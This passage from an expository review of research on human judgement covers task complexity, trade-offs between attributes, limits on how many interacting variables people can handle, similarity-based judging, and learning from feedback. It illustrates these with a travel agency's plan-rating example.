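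Tasks at work have more attributes than most laboratory tasks, and people have to combine them in several steps. Figliè and colleagues gave 134 managers three tasks based on a factory's data, with scores of 3, 9 and 31 on Wood's measure of complexity. The easiest was a question about consumption in May. In the second, the managers had to decide which cutting machine would benefit most from switching itself off when idle, given how long each machine sat idle and how much energy it used during that time. In the hardest, they had to choose machines for a maintenance crew, a process optimisation crew and a quality crew.

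| Complexity | Distinct cues | Mean accuracy score | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0.89 | 100 seconds |
| 9 | 4 | 0.85 | 194 seconds |
| 31 | 16 | 0.49 | 359 seconds |

Figliè and colleagues suggest that people at first handle extra complexity by taking longer, and that accuracy falls sharply only beyond some point. The table is consistent with this. From the easiest task to the middle one, the managers' time nearly doubled and their accuracy fell by five points. From the middle task to the hardest, their time nearly doubled again and their accuracy fell by 36 points.

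The links between the steps may not explain the big drop, since the simple calculation at the start of this section produces a similar one. Wood's component count, which counts a cue again for each act that uses it, was 3, 7 and 19 for the three tasks. If a manager handled each use correctly 96.3% of the time, and needed all of them to be correct, accuracy would be 0.89, 0.77 and 0.49. The last figure may match the managers' accuracy only by coincidence, since the scoring gave partial credit and the middle figure is too low. Even so, the study doesn't show whether the managers struggled with the number of cues or with how they fitted together, because both rose at once, unlike in an experiment by Graeme Halford and colleagues that varied how many variables interacted.

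There are other reasons for caution. Everyone did the tasks in the same order, with the hardest last. Only the easiest task had a single indisputable answer. Figliè and colleagues scored the managers' answers to the other two against a rule they considered defensible, so some reasonable answers may have scored badly.

Half of the managers used a dashboard of charts and tables, and half used a chatbot built on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The chatbot did not prevent the fall in accuracy. Its users scored about eight points higher than dashboard users on the easiest task, but on the hardest task they scored 0.47 and dashboard users scored 0.50, a difference too small to be reliable.

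### The size of the trade-offs

Two lists of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty. Consider three plans for the same trip, where the rater only has to say which is cheapest:

| | Flights | Hotel | Transfers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | £300 | £420 | £30 | £750 |
| Plan B | £310 | £450 | £40 | £800 |
| Plan C | £180 | £600 | £20 | £800 |

Plan A is £50 cheaper than each of the other two. This is obvious for plan B, because A costs less on every item. To compare A with plan C, the rater has to weigh A's £180 saving on the hotel against flights that are £120 more expensive and transfers that are £10 more expensive.

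Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, turn this difference into a number. For two options *x* and *y* with attribute weights *β*, they divide the overall difference in value by the sum of the differences on each attribute, ignoring signs:

ratio = |Σ *β*ₖ(*x*ₖ − *y*ₖ)| / Σ |*β*ₖ(*x*ₖ − *y*ₖ)|

The ratio for A against B is 50/50, or 1, the highest possible value, so there is nothing to trade off. The ratio for A against C is 50/310, or 0.16. Shubatt and Yang's theory is that a lower ratio makes a comparison harder, whatever the difference in value.

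Participants in the experiment chose between phone plans that had two, three or four attributes: the price of the device, a monthly fee, a charge for data and a quarterly fee for Wi-Fi. Each participant made 50 choices for an imaginary customer whose data use they knew, and half could earn a bonus that depended on how much they saved the customer. Ten of the 50 problems were repeats, which showed how often people contradicted themselves. The experiment covered 662 problems, with an average of 37 choices on each.

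When one plan was better on nearly every attribute, people changed their answer to a repeated problem about 5% of the time. When the trade-offs were largest, they did so more than four times as often. Mistakes also became more common as the trade-offs grew. Shubatt and Yang fitted a line to the rate at which people chose the more expensive plan. It rises from about 6% at a ratio of 1 to 32% as the ratio approaches 0, and is at 28% for plans A and C, whose ratio is 0.16. Controlling for the amount of money at stake didn't change the relationship, so people were not simply being careless about small savings.

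These participants didn't have to learn any weights, because they knew how much data the customer used and could have worked out exactly what each fee would cost. In cue-learning experiments, poor accuracy may mean only that people didn't learn how much each attribute matters. The phone plan results show that people also make mistakes when adding up attributes whose importance they know.

The ratio contains no term for the number of attributes, and adding an attribute can raise it, lower it or leave it unchanged. Suppose the three travel plans also list the cost of breakfast. If breakfast costs the same in A and C, the ratio stays at 0.16. If it is £60 cheaper in A, the ratio rises to 0.30 and the comparison becomes easier. If it is £40 more expensive in A, the ratio falls to 0.03. Longer lists are still harder on average, because the differences are more likely to partly cancel out. When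 each attribute is equally likely to favour either option and the differences are of similar size, the ratio is typically about 1/√*k* for *k* attributes, or 0.71 for two and 0.50 for four. On the fitted line, the error rate would rise from about 14% to 19% between those two values.

Shubatt and Yang estimate that their trade-off model captures 70% of the predictable variation in these choices, so the number of attributes could still have an effect of its own. Their task was also a choice between two options, whereas many raters judge one essay or travel plan at a time, with nothing to compare it to.

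### What an added attribute is worth

An extra attribute adds information as well as a burden. This benefit barely shows in Karelaia and Hogarth's table, where tasks with more attributes did not, on average, allow better predictions. Mean predictability was about 0.79 however many attributes there were. But when someone adds the arrival time to a plan that lacked it, all the old information is still there, so the best possible prediction can't get worse and usually gets better. The fall in achievement from 0.63 to 0.51 is therefore a difference between kinds of task, and can't be used to predict what would happen if the agency added another line to its plans.

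In the lens model, achievement is G·Rs times Re when C is 0, so a new attribute increases achievement whenever it raises Re by a larger proportion than it lowers G·Rs. *Does More Information Lead to Better Informing?* (Handzic, 2001) provides realistic values for Re. The task was to plan the next day's production for a fictitious firm that sold ice cream at Bondi Beach in Sydney. In a regression, one forecast cue explained 66% of the variation in sales, and three cues (temperature, sunshine and the number of visitors) explained 87%, so Re rose from 0.81 to 0.93. A planner with a G·Rs of 0.72 would have an achievement of 0.58 with one cue. With three cues, the planner would do better as long as G·Rs stayed above 0.63. If it dropped to 0.58, the mean for tasks with more than three attributes in the meta-analysis, achievement would fall to 0.54.

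Between those two values, the planner becomes more accurate as cues are added but falls further short of the accuracy the information allows. Whether the extra cues have helped or hurt depends on whether we measure accuracy or that shortfall.

Handzic used both yardsticks in a study of 28 graduate students, who each made 30 decisions. Half saw one good weather cue and half saw three. With one cue, the students' typical error was 2.7 times that of the best rule; with three, it was 4.0 times. Compared with the errors of a planner who ignores the weather and assumes that tomorrow's sales will equal today's, the students' errors were 6% smaller with one cue and 15% larger with three.

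The first result could have occurred without the students planning any worse. The best rule's errors are about 38% smaller with three cues, so a student who ignored the two extra cues would have gone from 2.7 to about 4.4. The second result would mean the extra cues did harm, but the evidence for it is weak. Handzic tested the 840 decisions as if they were independent, but they came from 14 people in each group, so the *p*-value of 0.034 overstates the strength of the evidence. The students were also not paid for accuracy.

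In the earlier research Handzic reviews, more information sometimes helped, sometimes hurt and sometimes made no difference. Casey (1980) found that loan officers with a moderate amount of information predicted bankruptcies better than those with less, but those with the most information did not. Other researchers found no effect of the amount of information on the accuracy of predictions from accounting reports or on the quality of production decisions. Davis, Lohse and Kottemann (1994) found that additional information made forecasts of companies' earnings substantially less accurate, whether or not it repeated what people already had. The tasks and measures of performance differed so much that a general rule in either direction would be surprising.

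### Confidence

Extra information affects confidence more consistently than it affects accuracy. In Oskamp's 1965 study of clinical judgement, people became more confident as they received more information about a case, but no more accurate. Paese and Sniezek (1991) found the same for predictions of sports results. The earnings forecasters in the study by Davis and colleagues grew more confident as their forecasts got worse. Even redundant information raised their confidence, and new information raised it further. Chervany and Dickson (1974) gave some people more raw data for production decisions, and those people made costlier decisions and were more confident in them.

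In an experiment by Peterson and Pitz (1988), students with more information about baseball teams predicted results more confidently and more accurately. But this was the only one of these five studies in which accuracy rose, while confidence rose in all five, so a rater's growing confidence is poor evidence that the extra information has helped.

People do notice, however, when a choice is hard. Shubatt and Yang asked their participants how likely it was that each choice was wrong. As the trade-offs grew from none to the largest possible, the average answer rose from about 13% to 25%, while the actual error rate rose from about 6% to 32%. The participants' estimates rose less than half as much as their error rate, so they overestimated their errors on the easy choices and underestimated them on the hard ones. If the travel agency let its raters decide which plans needed a second opinion,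 they would probably pick the right kind of plan but ask too rarely. If longer plans also made the raters feel better informed, they might ask less often as the plans became harder to judge.

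## Why interactions between attributes are hard to judge

When a rater compares trips by total cost, a £60 saving on breakfast is worth £60 whichever flight the client takes. The rater may add up the costs wrongly, but the value of each attribute is fixed. When attributes interact, the value of one depends on another. In the Lisbon example, the airport hotel improves a plan with a late flight but spoils one with an afternoon flight.

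### Counting the numbers in a rule

Suppose every attribute is a yes-or-no fact, such as whether the flight is late. An additive rule for *k* attributes then has *k* + 1 numbers, with a starting score and one weight per attribute. If any combination of attributes can have its own effect, the rule needs 2ᵏ numbers, one for each possible combination.

| Attributes | Additive rule | With an adjustment for every pair | With every possible interaction |
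|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 7 | 8 |
| 6 | 7 | 22 | 64 |
| 10 | 11 | 56 | 1,024 |

For six attributes, the 64 numbers are the starting score, 6 weights, 15 adjustments for pairs, 20 for triples, 15 for sets of four, 6 for sets of five and 1 for all six. In a real task most of the adjustments are probably close to zero, but a rater who is new to the task doesn't know which ones.

People have to see many cases before they encounter every combination of attributes. In the studies that Karelaia and Hogarth combined, people judged 88 cases on average. If six yes-or-no attributes vary independently and each is equally likely to be yes or no, someone who sees 88 cases will typically not see about 16 of the 64 possible combinations.

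A rule with a high-order interaction can be easy to apply. "Approve the plan only if all six checks pass" depends on a six-way product, but a rater can follow it by doing the checks one at a time and stopping at the first failure. The number of interacting attributes matters most when the rater has to discover the rule, or when nobody can state it so briefly.

Interactions can also make one attribute useless to a rater who overlooks another. Suppose the agency approves any plan that deserves at least 65 points. The afternoon flight with the hotel in town (90) and the late flight with the airport hotel (70) pass, while the other two combinations (60 and 20) fail. If the four combinations are equally common, half the plans with each flight pass, and so do half the plans with each hotel. A rater who knows both the flight and the hotel can always give the right verdict, but one who knows only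 one of them can do no better than chance.

Mathematicians call this a parity rule, because the answer is yes when an even number of conditions hold, however many conditions there are. For example, a hall light might have six switches that each reverse it, so that it is on whenever an even number of them are up. Someone who can see only five still has no idea whether the light is on. By contrast, if a score is the sum of six uncorrelated attributes with equal weights, a rater who ignores one of them can still reach an achievement of 0.91.

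A parity rule with six conditions is the extreme case, and few real judgements follow one. Under such a rule, the best additive rule has a predictability of zero, and partial knowledge does not improve accuracy.

### Reading four-way interactions from a graph

To find out how many interacting variables people can handle, psychologists need a task that people can't solve one variable at a time. Halford, Baker, McCredden and Bain (2005), in *How many variables can humans process?*, used graphs of statistical interactions. One of their topics was cake. People prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, but the strength of that preference may depend on the flavour, and the effect of flavour may depend in turn on whether the cake is iced. Here are some invented preference scores:

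| | Chocolate, fresh | Chocolate, frozen | Carrot, fresh | Carrot, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 60 | 50 | 70 | 40 |
| Iced | 65 | 50 | 85 | 35 |

Among plain cakes, freshness adds 10 points to the score of a chocolate cake and 30 to that of a carrot cake, an increase of 20. Among iced cakes, it adds 15 and 50, an increase of 35. The three-way interaction is the difference between those increases, 15 points, and working it out requires all eight scores. A fourth variable, such as whether the cake is rich or low-fat, adds another eight scores and another comparison.

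The participants were 30 academics who were used to interpreting this kind of data. Each problem consisted of a set of bar graphs and an incomplete verbal description, which the participants had to complete to match the graphs. The problems involved two to five variables. The psychologists timed the answers and asked the participants how confident they were in each solution.

A four-way interaction needs more bars and longer sentences than a three-way one, so comparing the two directly would not have separated the effect of the number of interacting variables from the effect of the amount to read. To keep the number of bars and the amount of text about equal, the psychologists compared one four-way interaction with a problem that contained two separate three-way interactions, and one three-way interaction with a pair of two-way ones.

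Participants were significantly slower and less accurate with four-way interactions than with three-way ones. With five-way interactions, they did no better than chance. Their confidence also fell, unlike that of the forecasters who grew more confident as they received more information. According to *How Much Can Your Mind Keep Track Of?* (2005), a press release about the study, participants said things such as "I kept losing information" after the harder problems.

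In *Generating distant analogies facilitates relational integration*, Du and Sun (2022) gave a version of the task to 86 students, most of whom knew little about interactions beforehand. The students received worked examples and practice, then chose among four descriptions of each graph, so guessing would give 25% correct.

| Problem | Correct answers | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| Two two-way interactions | 92% | 24 seconds |
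| One three-way interaction | 84% | 36 seconds |
| Two three-way interactions | 84% | 52 seconds |
| One four-way interaction | 72% | 65 seconds |

Combining the variables into one larger interaction reduced accuracy by 8 points in the first comparison and 12 in the second, even though the amount to read was similar. Students were also as accurate with two three-way interactions as with one, so the extra bars apparently didn't reduce accuracy, though they did take longer to read. However, students had practised more by the time they saw the pairs.

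These results suggest that accuracy declines gradually as more variables interact. Novices solved 72% of four-way problems, when guessing would give 25%, so they had not run out of capacity at four variables. Du and Sun didn't test five-way interactions, so their experiment can't confirm that accuracy falls to chance there. They also gave half the students a warm-up exercise that involved making up analogies, which made the students faster but had no detectable effect on how many problems they solved.

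### Relational complexity theory

The graph experiment tested a theory that Halford, Wilson and Phillips set out in *Processing capacity defined by relational complexity* (1998). They argue that mental load depends on how many related variables a person must consider together in a single decision. A task with many steps, such as counting the peas in a box, can be undemanding if each step is simple. They therefore define a task's complexity as the number of interacting variables in its most demanding step, assuming the person uses the easiest strategy available.

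Halford, Wilson and Phillips think adults can handle about four related variables at once, which they call a soft limit because people and studies vary. They give the example of choosing a restaurant. If the choice depends only on how much money someone has, it relates two variables, money and restaurant. The importance of the occasion adds a third if it matters more when there is plenty of money to spend. Hunger adds a fourth if it makes the person extravagant unless they are really poor.

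The two papers count four variables slightly differently. The 1998 paper includes the outcome as a variable, so four variables correspond to a three-way interaction, while the 2005 paper treats a four-way interaction as a structure of four variables. In a survey reported in the 1998 paper, 30 experienced academics and graduate students named the most complex interaction they could interpret with confidence. Ten said two-way, fourteen said three-way and six said four-way. Together, the papers suggest that a rater can usually judge three interacting attributes, and that four is about the most anyone can judge without simplifying the problem.

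People can simplify a judgment by combining several variables into a single unit, or chunk, as a speedometer does with distance and time. But this hides the relations between those variables. A driver who reads 60 km/h can't tell from the dial how the speed would change if the same journey took longer. Likewise, an experienced agent who links midnight arrivals with airport hotels may keep booking them out of habit after the railway introduces a later train.

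Another way is to take the variables in steps, as people do when they add long numbers column by column. Calculating the interaction in the cake table takes seven easy subtractions. A five-way interaction would take 31, so someone with a pencil who knew the procedure could calculate it without thinking about five variables at once. But people who don't know the procedure have to devise it, and Halford, Wilson and Phillips point out that this requires understanding how the whole problem fits together. The academics may therefore have failed with five-way interactions partly because they failed to plan the steps.

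Some relations can't be broken into smaller ones without losing information, and the 1998 paper gives a test for this. Suppose John played tennis at the school and football at the park, and Mark played football at the park. We can store these facts as two lists, one of who played which game and one of where each game was played. Matching the lists by game recovers the three original facts and nothing else. But if Mark also played football at the school, the second list links football to both places, and matching the lists produces the false statement that John played football at the school. Person, game and place then have to be stored together. In the Lisbon brief, separate lists of acceptable flights and acceptable hotels would fail in the same way, because they would allow the late flight with the hotel in town.

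Evidence from people with brain damage supports the distinction between the number of items and the number of relations. In a commentary published with the 1998 paper, James Waltz, Barbara Knowlton and Keith Holyoak describe an experiment in which people arranged cards by height after reading statements such as "Bob is taller than Fred". When the statements gave the names in order of height, people could add one name at a time to the end of a chain. Otherwise, they had to combine two statements, which made the problems harder even though the numbers of names and statements were the same. Patients with damage to the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, got over 80% of the easy problems right but did no better than chance on the hard ones. Healthy people and patients with damage elsewhere in the brain got over 80% right on both kinds.

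### Expertise and the four-variable limit

Expertise is the main difficulty for any fixed limit on how many variables people can handle. The education researcher John Sweller argues in another commentary that we can't say how many variables a task involves until we know which ones a particular person has already chunked. He gives the example of a puzzle that asks what day tomorrow is if five days after the day before yesterday is Friday. The answer is Wednesday, but most people find it surprisingly hard to work out. An arithmetic problem with the same logical structure is much easier. Sweller also cites experiments with versions of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, that differed only in their cover story but varied in difficulty by a factor of up to 16.

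Halford, Wilson and Phillips reply that problems with the same logical structure can involve different mental steps. People already know how to simplify an equation, so they can do it in small steps, but they have to invent a strategy for the problem about the days of the week. This is a fair answer, but it makes the theory harder to test, because researchers can explain any result if they wait to see how badly people did before deciding how many variables those people were considering at once. Halford, Wilson and Phillips accept that researchers need separate evidence of how people carry out a task before they can predict its difficulty.

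Margaret Chalmers and Brendan McGonigle object that people usually work through relations in sequence instead of considering many at once. Halford, Wilson and Phillips agree that people do this whenever they can, and say the theory already assumes it. So they disagree about how often a task prevents this, which is why the graphs of interactions are useful evidence.

The graphs were also unfamiliar. The psychologists chose them partly because participants could not have learned chunks for those patterns. We may therefore learn a good deal from the experiment about a rater who meets a new kind of plan, but rather little about an agent who has booked Lisbon a hundred times. The sample of 30 academics is too small and unusual to establish a limit for everyone. Du and Sun's larger sample supports the decline from three-way to four-way interactions, but the result for five-way interactions still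 comes only from the original group.

Psychologists also disagree about what the limit applies to. Morra, Patella and Muscella (2024), in *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*, compare a model with four units of capacity to one with seven, and consider how to measure the limit an open question. Oberauer (2019), in *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, proposes that people mainly lose track of which items belong together. In Oberauer's experiments, people who misremembered a word from a list usually gave another word from the same list, and very rarely one that hadn't appeared. If raters make similar mistakes, someone comparing several travel plans might remember a late flight and an airport hotel but not whether they belonged to the same plan. Under an additive rule, this mix-up might change each plan's score by only a few points, but it matters more when the hotel's suitability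 depends on the flight.

### More variables or more dependencies

If load depends on what people must consider together, adding variables shouldn't matter much as long as people can deal with them separately. Beckmann and Goode tested this by reanalysing data from 294 students at the University of Sydney, of whom 287 finished all the tasks. Each student worked with one of four computer-simulated systems. The student could change inputs with names like A, B and C, which affected outputs with names like U, V and W. After some instruction, students had seven attempts to bring the outputs to target values. Their scores ran from 0 for the worst possible inputs to 100 for the best.

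The systems differed in their numbers of variables, causal links and dependencies. The number of dependencies here means the largest number of influences on any one output.

| System | Variables | Links | Dependencies | Knowledge test | Control score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 6 | 3 | 1 | 98% | 90 |
| II | 6 | 6 | 2 | 51% | 57 |
| III | 12 | 12 | 2 | 63% | 57 |
| IV | 6 | 7 | 3 | 53% | 63 |

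System III had twice as many variables and links as system II, yet students controlled it equally well. This is hard to explain if difficulty depends on the total number of variables and links. System I, where no output had more than one influence, was far easier than the others. Students also knew much more about how it worked, but it was still easier after Beckmann and Goode adjusted for this knowledge.

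Students found system IV easier to control than system II, even though it had an output with three dependencies and should have been harder. Beckmann and Goode suggest that the targets in system IV may have let students ignore some of the influences and still come close. They offer this as speculation because they thought of it after seeing the result.

The number of dependencies correctly predicted two of the three comparisons with system II, the number of links predicted one, and the number of variables predicted none. This is stronger evidence against counting variables than for counting dependencies. The influences in these systems had fixed directions and strengths, so they added up and there were no interactions in the statistical sense. The study suggests that having to consider several influences together makes a task harder even without a product term.

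### When an additive approximation is good enough

People who can't represent every relation in a task often simplify it. Halford, Wilson and Phillips compare this to running an experiment with three factors and analysing only two at a time. Most of the conclusions would be correct, but the researcher would never discover a three-way interaction. In the University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005), Halford warns that overloaded workers may also simplify tasks and so make the wrong decision, especially under time pressure or in unusual circumstances.

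The simplest rule gives each attribute a fixed value and adds these values up. How much accuracy it loses depends on whether the interaction changes only the size of an attribute's effect or also its direction. Suppose a night is worth £10 to a client in an ordinary hotel and £20 in a better one, and stays last two or six nights. The four combinations are then worth £20, £40, £60 and £120. The attributes interact, because the better hotel adds £20 to a short stay and £60 to a long one. But the better hotel adds value in both cases, and if the combinations are equally common, the best additive rule's estimates still have a correlation of 0.96 with the true values.

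The corresponding figure was 0.62 for the flight and the hotel, where the effect changes direction, and it is zero for a parity rule. So a rater who ignores interactions can do well over many ordinary cases and still be badly wrong about a few. For example, if only one plan in fifty has a midnight arrival, always preferring the hotel in town will barely lower the rater's overall achievement.

### Judging by similarity to remembered cases

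A rater can also judge a new case by comparing it with old ones. *Pillars of judgment* (Hoffmann, 2014) gives the example of a tenant looking for a flat. The tenant may use a rule-based strategy, deciding how much size and a modern kitchen matter and adding these up. Or the tenant may notice that the floor plan resembles that of a former home and recall how pleasant it was to live there, which is a similarity-based strategy.

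Psychologists often describe the second strategy with an exemplar model, in which the judgement is an average of the right answers to remembered cases, weighted by how similar each case is to the new one:

judgement = (*s*₁*c*₁ + *s*₂*c*₂ + …) / (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + …)

Here *c* is the correct answer for a remembered case and *s* is that case's similarity to the new one. Suppose a rater remembers one Lisbon plan of each kind and its correct score. A remembered plan of the same kind as the new one has a similarity of 1, and each attribute that differs multiplies the similarity by 1/5.

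| Plan | Deserved score | Best additive rule | Exemplar model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afternoon flight, hotel in town | 90 | 70 | 76 |
| Afternoon flight, airport hotel | 60 | 80 | 64 |
| Late flight, hotel in town | 20 | 40 | 38 |
| Late flight, airport hotel | 70 | 50 | 62 |

The exemplar model moves the scores towards the middle, but it still ranks the right hotel first for each flight. The rater doesn't need to know that the attributes interact, or why the late flight matters, because the remembered scores already reflect the interaction.

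This helps explain an otherwise surprising result. Hoffmann, Bettina von Helversen and Jörg Rieskamp taught people to estimate how many small creatures various comic figures could catch. The figures had five features, such as ear shape, and the right answer depended on multiplying the features' effects, so an additive rule didn't fit well. During training, some participants also had to remember two or four letters while making each judgement. All participants then judged familiar and new figures without having to remember letters.

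Participants who had trained with more letters judged the new figures more accurately, although they had been no better or worse than the others by the end of training. Hoffmann and colleagues compared each person's judgements with those of an additive model and an exemplar model, and found that the exemplar model described more people in the group with the heaviest memory load. In a statistical analysis, this shift accounted for the gain in accuracy. Working out a rule takes working memory, and the letters apparently left people with too little to persist with a rule that was wrong for the task.

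In a second experiment, the right answer was a weighted sum. Remembering letters again led more people to judge by similarity, though the shift was smaller, and this time relying on similarity made their judgements of new cases less accurate. Similarity can do worse here partly because the exemplar model averages remembered answers, so unlike an additive rule, it can't score a new plan higher than the best one the rater has seen.

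Hoffmann's review of earlier experiments also suggests that people add attributes together by default. More of them rely on similarity when the attributes combine by multiplication, but in some non-linear tasks similarity doesn't work well straight away, and people go back to an additive rule that doesn't fit. In another of Hoffmann's studies, working memory was the better predictor of accuracy in tasks suited to a rule, while memory for past events was more closely linked to accuracy in tasks suited to similarity.

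Judging a new case by its similarity to known cases only works if similar cases usually have similar answers. Under a parity rule, the answer depends on whether the number of switches turned on is odd or even, so changing any one switch reverses it. If a rater compared a new combination of six switches with the six combinations that differ from it by one switch, all six would have the opposite answer. Most interactions are much less severe, but changing a single character in a working line of code can make it fail.

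Judging by similarity also requires the rater to know how earlier cases turned out. An agent who has seen a hundred Lisbon plans but never learned which ones left clients stranded can remember only their own verdicts. Relying on those verdicts to judge similar plans would make the agent more consistent, but it would also lead them to repeat their mistakes.

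## How a rater learns from outcomes

Suppose the travel agency starts telling its rater the correct rating for each plan. The rater can then use each error to adjust how much weight they give each attribute.

### The delta rule

Psychologists often describe this kind of learning with the delta rule, which adjusts each weight after every case:

change in weight = learning rate × error × attribute value

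The error is the true value minus the judgement. The learning rate, usually well below 1, sets how much a single case changes the weights. *Predicting continuous outcomes* (2026) describes the rule as a common way to model learning from one trial to the next.

Suppose a new rater scores the extras in each plan without knowing what any of them is worth, so every weight starts at zero. An extra has a value of 1 if the plan includes it and 0 if not, and the learning rate is 0.1. The first plan includes breakfast and a free airport transfer. The rater's judgement is 0, and the agency then reveals that the extras deserve 10 points. The error is 10, so the weights for breakfast and the transfer each rise by 0.1 × 10 × 1 = 1. The weights of the other extras don't change because their value is 0.

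Perhaps this client values the transfer but not breakfast. The rule raises both weights anyway, because a single outcome can't separate them. If the next plan has the same two extras, the judgement is 2, the error is 8, and both weights rise to 1.8. If the two extras always come together, both weights approach 5, and the rater scores every plan correctly without knowing what either extra is worth. The rater discovers the mistake only when a plan includes breakfast without a transfer, gives it 5 points, learns that it deserves none, and lowers the weight of breakfast to 4.5.

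### Assigning credit

Working out which attribute caused an outcome is called the credit assignment problem. *Computational mechanisms of distributed value representations and mixed learning strategies* (2021) gives the example of a stomach ache after a meal with many ingredients. Any ingredient or combination of ingredients could have caused it, and the person may never eat the same combination again.

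The delta rule gradually solves the problem if the attributes vary separately, because it compares each outcome with the combined prediction from all the attributes present. A simpler learner might adjust each attribute's weight as if that attribute were the only one present. If breakfast and the transfer always came together, this learner would move both weights towards 10 and eventually give 20 points to a plan worth 10.

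People seem to mix the two methods. In *Human curriculum learning of a cue combination task*, Mi and Summerfield (2026) asked people to predict sun or rain from geometric shapes, each of which counted as evidence for one or the other. One group of 50 trained mostly on one shape at a time, while another group of 59 saw three at a time from the start. Both groups then judged sets of three shapes without feedback. The people who had trained on single shapes were more accurate, even though they had less experience with sets of three. Two further experiments gave the same result, and in one the advantage extended to combinations that neither group had seen in training.

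Mi and Summerfield fitted several learning models to these choices. The model that fit best combined the two methods, sometimes using the joint prediction and sometimes crediting each shape as if it had appeared alone. The methods are identical when only one shape is on the screen, which would explain why the simpler training worked better. But the evidence from the shapes was additive, so the experiment doesn't show that people can learn interactions this way. For example, a rater who studied flights and hotels separately wouldn't learn that a midnight arrival changes which hotel is best.

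People also give credit to features they know are irrelevant. In *Automatic value learning results in counterproductive human behavior* (Ben-Artzi, Pereg and colleagues, 2026), 504 people repeatedly chose between two coloured options to win coins. The chance of winning depended on the colour, and the computer decided at random which option appeared on the left. The instructions explained this, and everyone had to pass a quiz on it before starting. Even so, when the next choice was between two other colours, people were about four percentage points more likely to choose the same side again if it had just won than if it had lost.

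The effect persisted in a second group of 158 people after three consecutive days of practice. It also appeared when location mattered and colour didn't, and it was stronger in people with less working memory capacity. Similarly, a travel agency's rater might come to trust plans with a particular layout after seeing several good ones in a row, despite knowing that the layout is unrelated to their quality.

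### What an ideal learner could extract

A perfect statistician with the same feedback would learn additive weights quickly. Suppose the attributes are independent, all the variables have a standard deviation of 1, and Re is 0.8. The part of the criterion that the attributes can't predict then has a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.8²), or 0.6. After 100 cases, the standard error of each weight (the typical error in estimating it) is about 0.6/√100 = 0.06. If four attributes matter equally, their true weights are 0.4, so the statistician's typical error would be about 15% of each weight.

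Weights are harder to estimate when attributes are correlated. If two attributes correlate at 0.8, the standard error of their weights rises to 0.06/√(1 − 0.8²), or 0.10. The learner's predictions lose much less accuracy, because an overestimate of one weight tends to go with an underestimate of the other.

This learner's matching (G) would be about 0.99 after 100 cases with four equally important, independent attributes. The people in Karelaia and Hogarth's meta-analysis averaged 0.71 when there were more than three attributes. Some of them never saw outcomes, but for those who did, a lack of information explains little of the gap.

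Interactions take more cases to learn. With six yes-or-no attributes, there are 64 combinations, so 100 cases provide fewer than two observations of each on average. To estimate the average score of every combination with a standard error of 0.06, the learner would need 100 cases of each, or 6,400 in all. Rare combinations take even longer. If one plan in fifty has a midnight arrival, 100 plans will include only about two, and both may have the same kind of hotel.

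A learner who suspected one particular interaction would need far fewer cases. If each attribute is equally likely to be a yes or a no, the weight of a single product term is about as easy to estimate as any other weight. But if the learner tested all 57 interactions among six attributes and none were real, about three would still pass the usual 5% significance test by chance. So a rater could in principle learn an additive task from about a hundred outcomes, but would need many more to discover an unknown interaction.

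### Limits on human learning

In *Testing learning mechanisms of rule-based judgment*, Hoffmann, von Helversen and Rieskamp (2019) found that the delta rule alone describes people poorly. They first applied it to an earlier experiment in which people made 250 judgements from four cues. They compared it with a regression refitted to each person's latest 50 judgements, which tracks changes in the weights people gave the cues but doesn't explain them. The delta rule's errors in predicting people's judgements were almost twice as large as the regression's.

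They then tried adding three psychological mechanisms to the rule:

- With decay, the learning rate falls as people gain experience.
- With attention, each cue has its own learning rate, which depends partly on how conspicuous the cue is and how its weight has changed recently.
- With a capacity limit, the sizes of the weights can't add up to more than a fixed total. If an update takes them over the limit, the model subtracts the same amount from each weight, stopping at zero.

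For example, if the limit is 1 and an update produces weights of 0.5, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, the total is 0.5 over the limit, so each of the four weights loses 0.125. Under this model, a person who starts to rely more on one attribute has to rely less on the others, and may end up ignoring the least important ones.

To tell the models apart, Hoffmann and colleagues asked 51 people to estimate comic figures' catches, as in their experiments with remembered letters. This time there were four cues, and the answers ranged from 0 to 50. People made 400 estimates and saw the right answer after each one. The weights of the four cues were 4, 3, 2 and 1 for the first 200 estimates and 0, 0, 4 and 6 for the rest. People knew from the instructions that the task might change, but not when.

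The typical error (the root mean square) fell from 9.1 in the first 25 trials to 6.2 just before the change. It jumped to 10.6 after the change and fell to 7.4 by the end. The cues determined the right answer exactly, so a person could have worked out the first rule on paper from five suitable figures, but most people were still well short of it after 200.

| Model | People it described best | People whose second half it predicted best |
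|---|---|---|
| Delta rule with capacity limit | 34 | 23 |
| Delta rule with decay | 13 | 8 |
| Delta rule with attention | 3 | 7 |
| Delta rule alone | 1 | 5 |
| No learning about the cues | – | 8 |

The second column is the harder test, because the researchers fitted the models to the first 200 trials and then used them to predict the rest. The capacity model ranked first in both columns. It is also consistent with the earlier finding that people's matching gets worse when there are more than three attributes, since a fixed total has to be divided among more weights.

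Still, the capacity model gave the best fit for fewer than half of the participants in the harder test, and people differed greatly in how well they adapted to the change. Hoffmann and colleagues also tried a Bayesian model, which represents the uncertainty in each weight. It described the judgements slightly better than the capacity model and predicted the second half about equally well. The experiment is therefore good evidence against the plain delta rule, but weaker evidence that a capacity limit explains why it fails.

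### Good judgements with bad outcomes

The comic figures always caught the number of animals that their features implied, but real outcomes depend partly on luck. For example, a rater may rightly approve a travel plan, and then an airline strike makes the client's trip miserable. If the rater treats the client's complaint as evidence about the plan, they will lower attribute weights that were correct.

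We can calculate how much this reduces the accuracy of someone who follows the delta rule. Suppose the learner has had a lot of practice with four independent, normally distributed attributes and an Re of 0.8. The learner's weights are now correct on average, but each new outcome moves them slightly away from the correct values.

| Learning rate | Cases needed to halve the initial error in the weights, on average | Consistency (Rs) | Achievement |
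|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 34 | 0.99 | 0.79 |
| 0.1 | 7 | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| 0.2 | 3 | 0.80 | 0.64 |

The learner who reacts most strongly to each outcome learns fastest at first but is the least accurate in the long run. All three learners have the right weights on average, so the lost accuracy comes entirely from inconsistency. A learner could avoid this by starting with a high learning rate and lowering it with experience, as in the decay model, but would then be slow to notice if the task changed.

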